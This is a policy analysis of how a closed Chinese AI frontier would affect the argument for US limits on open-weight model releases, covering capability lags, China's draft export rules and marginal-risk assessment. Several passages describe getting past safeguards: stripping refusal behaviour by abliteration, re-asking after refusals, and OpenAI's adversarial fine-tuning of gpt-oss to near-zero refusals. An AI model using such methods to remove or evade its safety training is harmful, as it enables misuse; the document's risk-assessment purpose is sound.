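# How a closed Chinese frontier would change the case for US limits on open-weight release

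## Open weights, who supplies them, and what a US release limit is

Open-weight AI models have trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. In 2026 the strongest of them come mostly from Chinese companies, while the leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers. Washington is debating whether the government should limit what American developers publish. Opponents of such limits argue that anyone who cannot get an American model can download a Chinese one. That argument holds only while Chinese developers keep publishing, and export rules that Beijing proposed on 16 October 2026 could stop some of them. When Shivam (2026) described the rules in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, they were still a draft, open for comment until 15 November.

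### What a downloader can do that a hosted user cannot

A large language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model can predict and then generate text. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that the weights hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can therefore run the model. Most developers keep their training data and training code private even when they publish weights. Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that most of the "open" models the paper covers are open-weight only.

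The alternative is hosted access, where the model runs on servers the provider controls and people or programs reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can read the traffic, refuse a request, change the model overnight or cut a customer off, and a government can order it to do so. The US Commerce Department did this on 12 June 2026. National Law Review recounts that an unpublished letter required export licences before Anthropic could offer its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Most of the world lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks.

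Nobody can switch off a model by letter when it sits on the user's own machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, lists what users gain from having the weights. They can run the model privately, without sending data back to its developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, and build on a version that nobody will alter or retire. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), downloaded the Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and ran the model on its own cloud servers without sending any queries to the developer.

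Hardware limits where open-weight models can run. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, but other companies can host it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it ran out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights would let Moonshot draw on capacity that other firms had already built. TechInformed confirms that the weights came out later, under a custom licence. Much open-weight use therefore still happens on servers, but the developer does not control which ones.

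Users who have a model's weights can also avoid or remove its safeguards. A host's monitoring, request-screening classifiers and bans on abusive accounts don't apply to a downloaded copy. Other protections are in the weights, chiefly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI describes these as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, and CAISI mentions one technique, abliteration, that strips out refusal behaviour. An attacker often would not need such a technique. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions in CAISI's tests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working software exploits step by step. DeepSeek's V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's testers, who got round this by asking again.

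Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. A provider that finds a dangerous capability in a hosted model can patch the safeguards or withdraw the model. After an open release, copies spread to private machines where no one can monitor them, and AISI concludes that the risk of misuse is persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous capabilities. A developer who delays a release can still publish later. If Chinese developers closed their next models, every model they had already released would stay in circulation.

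### Who publishes the strongest weights

Five Chinese developers come up most often. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Alibaba, the technology group, publishes the Qwen family in many sizes. Moonshot makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. MiniMax specialises in coding and in agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly.

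American companies also publish weights, but for weaker models. OpenAI has its gpt-oss models and Google its Gemma family, but both companies offer their most capable models only through hosted access. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family, and the start-up Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in December 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between models' answers. Twenty-two releases from five Chinese labs ranked above it, and the only other non-Chinese entry in the top 25 was Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral. They warn that developers can game such leaderboards, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar pattern. In Epoch's May 2026 data,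 gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 about 152 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro about 159. Neither comparison includes Inkling, which came later.

Chinese models are also widely used, though how widely depends on the measure. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. The Chinese lead was much larger in derivatives (models adapted from a published one), with 63% of new derivatives in September 2025 built on a Chinese base. By mid-2026, according to National Law Review, Qwen alone had passed one billion downloads and formed the base of roughly 40% of new derivatives. The same article puts Chinese models at about 61% of the tokens (units of text) passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Axios'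 *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that the five most-used models there were all Chinese and open-weight.

These numbers don't measure market share, because anyone can run open weights on any adequate machine and no central source records all the use. A download count records only that someone fetched a file, which may serve nobody or a million customers. OpenRouter's figures exclude companies that run Qwen in their own data centres and companies that buy directly from OpenAI. They also measure volume of text, which favours cheap models doing routine work. Chinese models are cheap. AISI estimated that one long cyberattack simulation cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The usage figures establish that Chinese weights are widely used, but not how many users need downloadable weights and how many just want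 a low price.

### How far open weights trail the frontier

The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time. Lag is the time between when a capability first appears in any model and when it first appears in downloadable weights. In most measurements from 2026, the lag is between four and eight months, depending on who measured it and with what tests.

Epoch AI's latest general estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models, from 29 May 2026, is four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model on its index, found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better, and averaged the lags. The test is generous because an open model only has to beat the older leader in 5% of statistical resamplings of the benchmark scores, so a model that probably still trails can count as having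 caught up. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch suspects that its method understates the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs do not always release their best models.

CAISI's estimates of the overall lag are longer. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today reports that this result is based on nine benchmarks in five areas and puts the model near the level of GPT-5, from August 2025. For GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, the closest American match was GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The individual scores in CAISI's report show that the gap varies widely with the test.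 On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

AISI tested models' skill at cyberattacks with 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, and found GLM-5.2 level with the best closed models of four months earlier. Both AISI and CAISI matched it to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. AISI also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and they contain no active defenders. It puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it measured through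 most of 2025.

AISI added that this did not show whether open models would match the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Later results are mixed. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models, although it finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their two figures do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

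All of this describes the best open model, which in 2026 happens to be Chinese. The gap between open and closed models therefore looks the same as the gap between Chinese and American models. The two gaps would diverge under a closed Chinese frontier, in which the leading Chinese developers do not publish the weights of their most capable models. Chinese labs might stay six months behind American ones while open models fell a further month behind every month, until another developer released a more capable open model than the last Chinese one.

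### Two US policies that people confuse

A release limit is a US rule that forbids, delays or requires a licence for publishing the weights of some American models. It would apply to developers such as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. A restriction on using Chinese models would instead apply to American companies and agencies that want to run Qwen or GLM, and would not limit what American developers publish. People may call both policies "restricting open models", but someone can consistently favour one and oppose the other.

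They also differ in whom they affect. A ban on use applies only inside the US, so Hugging Face would lose access to GLM-5.2 while a criminal group abroad would keep its copy. Hugging Face used that model to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A release limit denies the American model to downloaders everywhere but does not restrict the Chinese one. As of August 2026, the US government had done little to restrict publication. The Next Web noted that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly did not cover open models. On use, National Law Review already warns companies exposed to US export controls that how they interact with a Chinese model can put them in violation.

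### The argument from Chinese closure

The argument concerns release limits only. It turns on counterfactual availability: whether, and how soon, people could get comparable weights from another source if a given model were not released. In four numbered premises, the last of which follows from the other three, it runs:

1. **Foreign weights make US limits futile.** While Chinese developers publish weights comparable to those a US rule would hold back, the rule keeps the capability from almost nobody, and an American release adds little harm beyond what people could already do (its marginal risk is small).
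2. **Chinese closure removes those weights.** If the leading Chinese developers stop publishing their most capable models, people who want comparable new weights can no longer get them from China.
3. **The main objection to limits then weakens.** Opponents can no longer reply that whatever an American developer withholds, a Chinese developer will supply.
4. **So limits become easier to defend.** The claim is comparative: the case for a US release limit is stronger under a closed Chinese frontier than under an open one, whether or not it is strong enough to justify any particular rule.

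## Ways a Chinese frontier can be closed, and how far closure has gone

Premise 2 is that people lose access to comparable new weights if the leading Chinese developers stop publishing their best models. Developers can stop in several ways, some of which reduce access far less than others. Published weights stay in circulation, so a "fall" in downloadable capability here means that the models people can download are less capable than they would have been if developers had kept publishing as before.

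One company's decision to withhold a model matters only to the extent that the model is better than the best published alternative. If Alibaba withholds a flagship while Moonshot publishes an equally strong model in the same week, someone who wants the strongest downloadable model loses almost nothing. This is why the definition of a closed Chinese frontier refers to leading developers in the plural.

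### Six forms of closure

In the simplest case, a company never publishes a model's weights and offers only hosted access. Downloadable models then fall further behind hosted ones with each generation withheld, unless a rival publishes something as good.

Publishing weights late sets open models back less than withholding them permanently. If every developer waited three months between launching a model and publishing its weights, open models would trail three months further behind, but the gap would not keep growing. On launch day, though, outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer will publish the weights later or not at all.

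Some companies publish the weights of their small models and keep the flagship's private. The most capable open model is then the best small one, which is weaker than the flagship but still improves over time. Many users lack the hardware for anything larger and would hardly be affected, but a large company or a well-funded hacking group with rented servers would notice the difference.

A developer can also publish the full weights of a model after training dangerous abilities out of it. This lowers downloadable capability in one field, such as cyberattacks, but not in others. A model that never saw the offensive material gives an attacker less to recover than one that was only trained to refuse requests, although a user with suitable data could still teach it some of what the developer left out. In a November 2026 Bloomberg article by Ding and Anderson, Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety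 firm Fangcun AI, said that stripping such material from training was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

The effect of a state licence depends on how officials use it. If they approve every application immediately, the developer only has to file a form, and downloadable capability doesn't fall. If they refuse every application, the result is the same as if no company ever published. Officials can switch between these policies without changing the written rule.

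Finally, a developer may have released every model it has while its next one is late. The capability of downloadable models then stops rising even though nobody has withheld anything.

### What developers published and withheld in 2026

In spring 2026 the first of these forms seemed to be prevailing. *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services on its own cloud. Z.ai was doing the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Tencent already sold its flagship Hunyuan models through an API, and Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed while it opened older generations. The leading Chinese video-generation models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, were also closed. ChinaTalk attributed the change to money and expected open releases to continue mainly among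 models slightly behind the Chinese frontier.

For several months, Chinese labs moved toward open release instead. DeepSeek released V4 in April with downloadable weights, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, and published the weights afterwards. Alibaba made the clearest reversal. On 13 August it released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, its first open-weight model from its top "Max" tier, according to Lv (2026), *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. DeepSeek published the official version of V4 Pro on the same day. It scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, up from 12.8 for the preview version.

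Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai also released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but only after it had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. This precaution delayed the release but did not reduce the capability available to downloaders.

Alibaba then changed course again. Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that it had unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without weights, so users could not download or customise the full version. They do not give the edition's name or number, or say whether Alibaba plans to publish the weights later. Their phrase "full version" may mean that a smaller version can be downloaded. Alibaba may therefore be withholding the weights permanently, publishing them late or opening only its small models. Kimi K3 was also available only as a hosted model when it launched.

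The same report describes the year's main examples of developers using training to remove abilities. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Ding and Anderson, recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot combine weaker offensive abilities with better defensive ones. They give no test scores, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Attack and defence share many skills, such as finding flaws in someone else's code, so it would be surprising if a model got much better at one while getting worse at the other. Independent tests like those AISI and CAISI ran on earlier Chinese models could settle this.

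Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as a large open release for every purpose except cyberattack. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), a 21 November article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, reported that Moonshot had recently published the model's complete weights. It called K3.1 Pro the open model with the most parameters in the world. If that is right, K3.1 Pro has at least 2.8 trillion parameters, the number in Kimi K3, which is also downloadable.

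The article also lists Hy4 among the month's notable releases but does not say outright that Tencent published its weights. If Tencent did, it moved from closed to open between April and November, while Alibaba moved the other way. Less capable models also continued to appear. China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them at a time. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) describes it as an open-weight model that the company pretrained on 8,192 Huawei chips.

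A judgment in April that the Chinese frontier had closed would have been wrong by August, and one hosted flagship in November is weaker evidence of closure than the several that ChinaTalk counted in spring. By November, however, the Chinese government had proposed rules of its own.

### What Announcement 48 would restrict

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of "prohibited" technologies, which companies may not export, and "restricted" ones, which they may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 entries to it. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement 48, 2026) assigns 23 of the 40 to AI and the rest to biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's briefing *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six prohibited and 17 restricted entries among the 23.

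The prohibited entries are narrow. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists systems that generate malicious code, adapt it to evade detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ban would also cover high-performance agents for those same settings, some tools for verifying whether media are genuine, and large models that companies train on China's "core data" and offer as services. An ordinary Qwen or Kimi model would not obviously fall under any of these. But a general model good enough at writing attack code might, which gives developers a reason to weaken that ability before release.

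The restricted entries cover much more of commercial AI. They include tools for finding software vulnerabilities, several agent technologies, chip design, and the networking that joins more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster. One entry covers models trained on "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model is exempt from that entry if the important data is lawfully public or makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that the developer also meets conditions on security, on the model's outputs and on what the data adds to research in sensitive fields.

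For open weights, the most important entry covers the core technology of large models. That means the weights themselves and also checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model falls under the entry if it passes any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that researchers count to measure computing effort;
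- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Sources differ on whether a model must meet both the data rule and the size or ranking tests to be restricted. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the draft would restrict models that use important data and are also very large or highly ranked. Both law firms treat the data rule and the tests as separate entries, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal adds that a model outside the data entry can still fall under the entry on core technology. The law firms' reading, which would make the controls considerably wider, is more likely to be right because they work through the draft entry by entry.

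### Which models each test would catch

When the draft came out, no Chinese model had reached its computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk's (2026) analysis of the draft cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that. The same threshold appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and is in California's SB 53.

Epoch's data showed four Chinese models already above the parameter test's threshold of 2 trillion in October: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The two Qwen models may be closely related, since Lv describes the downloadable Qwen as a Max-tier model. Kimi K3.1 Pro now belongs on the list too, if it is as large as People's Daily suggests. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no models above the threshold, but all four had models near or above 1 trillion parameters,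 and ChinaTalk expected their next releases to exceed 2 trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

A threshold based on parameters suits Chinese developers' designs better than one based on training operations. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the network works on any given piece of text. These models take less computing to train than their size suggests, so a computing threshold underrates them. But developers choose the number of parameters, so they could stop just short of 2 trillion. If Z.ai's claims hold up, they can also do without the extra size. The company says GLM-5.4, which it released in late November and built on a model of 750 billion parameters, performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion.

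The ranking test is the broadest and the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk, a model can qualify through overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use worldwide, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The draft does not name the bodies whose rankings count, and rankings often disagree. If OpenRouter's usage table counted, the test would have covered the five Chinese models that led it in July. A cheap, popular model well below the frontier could therefore need a licence while a stronger but less popular one did not. Because rankings change, a developer could also avoid needing a licence by delaying publication until ten competitors had overtaken its model.

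### Why the draft would not by itself stop open release

The exemptions matter as much as the thresholds. The ministry answered questions about the draft when it published it, and ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the answers in full. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. For a model on the restricted list, that test gives the following results.

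| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website, software service or lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Weights already in the public domain | Outside the controls |
| New open-source publication | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | An export that can qualify for an automatic licence |
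| Other installation on servers abroad | An export that needs a licence |

The exemption for public technology covers only models that people can already download, because a new model's weights are not in the public domain until the developer publishes them. New releases therefore depend on the automatic licence, under which the ministry says exports would go out more or less as soon as the company reports them. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety, encourage open-source*, an article in the state-run Global Times, translates this as "proceed upon registration". The ministry says it chose this approach to support open-source AI.

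On paper, the draft would let developers go on publishing even their largest models. Three features could still reduce what they publish. First, the automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish a new model that met the entry on malicious code, which is a ban. Second, publishing a restricted model requires at least an automatic licence, while selling only hosted access to it requires none, which puts a small extra burden on open release. Third, once every new flagship model needs a licence, officials can slow or refuse that licence without writing a new law. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the exemptions and easier procedures as settled until the final catalogue and accompanying rules appear.

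The draft also gives developers a reason to publish early. ChinaTalk points out that because released weights fall outside the controls, a company with a large model nearly ready gains by releasing it before the rules are final. Developers may therefore have moved some open releases from 2027 to late 2026, and a drop in releases after the rules take effect would not necessarily mean that the state had blocked any.

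### The registration that already applies

One part of Announcement 48, a registration requirement, took effect on the day the ministries issued it. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register on a MOFCOM website before it exports any of the listed technologies. The requirement also covers exports already under way. MOFCOM requires registration when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or passes control of the technology to a foreign owner, and in any other case the ministry specifies. The company states who is exporting and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and roughly what it is worth. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

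The four occasions don't explicitly include open-source publication. ChinaTalk notes, however, that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open-source releases. Publishing weights under a licence that lets foreigners use them also looks much like licensing technology for use abroad.

At least two developers seem to have registered for that purpose. Late on 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, translates the claim as saying that they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds as if they were given permission. The Chinese wording in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* is closer to saying that the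 companies had completed their open-sourcing and overseas licensing. That reading fits the law better, since Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that registration is a separate procedure from licensing, meant to gather information and guard against risks.

The claim comes from one state-linked account, and neither company had replied to Reuters when Stan wrote. The quoted sentence doesn't identify the models. Neither company can have registered a model then on the market because of its size, since neither had one above 2 trillion parameters and no Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations. Either the companies thought they met the ranking test or another entry, or they registered to be safe. Still, if the account is accurate, two leading developers got through the new procedure within a week and were free to publish.

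Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder test of the interim system because it probably exceeds the parameter threshold. It is missing from ChinaTalk's October list of models above 2 trillion parameters, so Moonshot almost certainly published it after registration became compulsory. Neither People's Daily nor Ding and Anderson say whether Moonshot registered. Either way, People's Daily, the Communist Party's own newspaper, celebrated the release, which is hard to reconcile with a policy, at least in November, of keeping the largest models in China.

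The catalogue was still a proposal in early December. The comment period ended on 15 November, and no final version had surfaced by 3 December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm's page dated 3 December, still calls it a consultation draft. But the page describes the comment period in the present tense, so the firm may have written the text some weeks earlier.

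### When the next model is simply late

Two of the most important Chinese releases expected after November face delays for reasons that have little to do with Beijing. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, says Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027.

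One cause is a campaign by American companies against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The Reuters sources said that safeguards against distillation have slowed Moonshot and partly explain why GLM-5.5 is late. One of them said Moonshot had switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. CSET notes that MOFCOM has rejected the American accusations and called distillation common in both countries.

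The other cause is a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. American export controls already kept Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, but Chinese developers could rent them in data centres elsewhere. Operators outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips supply. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that some operators already providing these services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that the department will decide case by case.

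Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that anti-distillation measures and computing limits affect different stages of development. Developers use other models' outputs mainly in post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks, so anti-distillation measures slow intermediate releases first. Computing limits affect pretraining, the long and expensive run that produces a new flagship. Moonshot is badly exposed to these limits because it rents its training capacity and prefers providers abroad. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge says Alibaba is in the same position, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

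There is still little evidence of an actual slowdown. At the end of November, GLM-5.5 was only weeks late. Kimi K4 wasn't late, because Moonshot's last three major releases came about six months apart, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, which would put the next one in January 2027. The estimate that Moonshot will take a year or more between releases assumes that it loses all its overseas computing, and case-by-case licensing may not cut off all of it. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe.

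Even if the delays turn out to be long, they would not meet the definition of closure, because a developer that has published its best model is open, however slowly it works. Hosted users would be waiting too, so the Chinese frontier and the best Chinese weights would slow down together and no gap would open between them. Someone waiting for better weights would still be no better off than if Z.ai and Moonshot had finished their models and kept them private, which would be closure. The distinction also matters for judging Chinese intentions. If American rules keep a model from existing, its absence is not evidence of whether Beijing or the developer would have released it.

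A rough way to separate the two is to check whether the developer offers a hosted model stronger than any it has published. If so, it is withholding something, at least for now; otherwise the problem is more likely supply. The check misses models that a company uses only internally. It could also be inconclusive for GLM-5.5, which Z.ai designed with about 3 trillion parameters, so under the draft rules it would need a licence for publication but not for hosted access. If it appears in 2027 only as a hosted service, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the state, the company's finances or a temporary delay was responsible.

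### How closed the frontier was in early December 2026

By the definition used here, China's frontier was still mostly open on 3 December 2026. Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its newest large model, with weaker offensive cyber abilities. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was downloadable, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered to publish and license models abroad. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was downloadable, but The Business Times does not say whether GLM-5.4 is. Of the five developers most often in the news, only Alibaba was known to be withholding its newest flagship, and it had published the weights of an earlier one in August. If the unnamed Qwen is China's strongest model, then the best Chinese model is closed, but no published scores show that it is the strongest. Cyberattack skills were the only area in which developers had begun holding back more widely.

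## What a US limit prevents when others release and when they do not

In December 2026, an attacker who could not get a new American model could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. A US release limit would have denied that attacker a capability only if the American model did the harmful task better than all three, and only until someone else published an equally capable one. Chinese closure would make that advantage last longer. How much longer, and how much that matters, depends on two quantities that people often confuse.

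### Counterfactual availability and marginal risk

Counterfactual availability is the earliest date on which a given group of people could get weights with a given ability if the American developer did not publish its own. The ability has to be specific. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro may match an American model at ordinary programming but fall short of it at cyberattacks, because Moonshot weakened its cyberattack skills before release.

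Marginal risk is a difference in expected harm between two worlds. In one the developer publishes the weights, in the other it keeps them, and everything else runs as it otherwise would:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk in nearly this way, as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Suppose an American model is better than anything else people can download on the day of its release, and a Chinese developer publishes an equal one four months later. A comparison with existing models shows a positive marginal risk. A comparison over time, between the world with the American release and the world without it, also shows that the difference shrinks to about nothing after four months. A closed Chinese frontier would change which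 models become available later, so its effect on the marginal risk of any one American release shows up only in the comparison over time.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), users can weaken a model's protections by fine-tuning it after release, and frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Both are further reasons not to rely on a single comparison at launch. The framework recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

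### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, one type of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
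4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. They noted that attackers had long used fuzzers (programs that feed software odd inputs until it breaks) and free attack toolkits, and that defenders could run the same tools first. They also knew of no successful malicious use of open models to find vulnerabilities. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and the model's developer could do little to stop them.

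Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded only that those studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that the risks were absent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the size of the counterfactual risk as unclear.

The low rating for vulnerability discovery dates from February 2024. It was based on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The first assumption partly holds, since the strongest models are still closed and their developers can give defenders early access. The second is much less certain after the jump in models' cyber ability that AISI recorded in April 2026.

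The most useful part of the framework for the Chinese question is its treatment of baselines. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations as well as the present one. In their example, a developer offers the same model only through an API, so the analyst has to ask how good the API's safeguards are. A world without new Chinese weights is another such baseline. Even a complete assessment against that baseline wouldn't settle whether to restrict a release because, as they acknowledge, the framework doesn't weigh the risks of openness against its benefits.

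### What OpenAI compared gpt-oss with

OpenAI ran the most detailed public comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a capable adversary could make the model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the adversary had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a model of this quality from scratch.

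OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss as an adversary might, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. One round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its abilities. Further training targeted biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and cybersecurity, with 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system.

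For biology they compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. All three are Chinese.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge about producing biological threats | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a threat | Within noise of all three |
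| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Significantly better than all three |
| Four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing, on average |

On most of the tests, another open model performed at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release, which had neither the hostile fine-tuning nor a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability people could already download but would not substantially advance it.

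In the cybersecurity half of the study, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with OpenAI's closed model o3, not with any Chinese model. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. No model succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.

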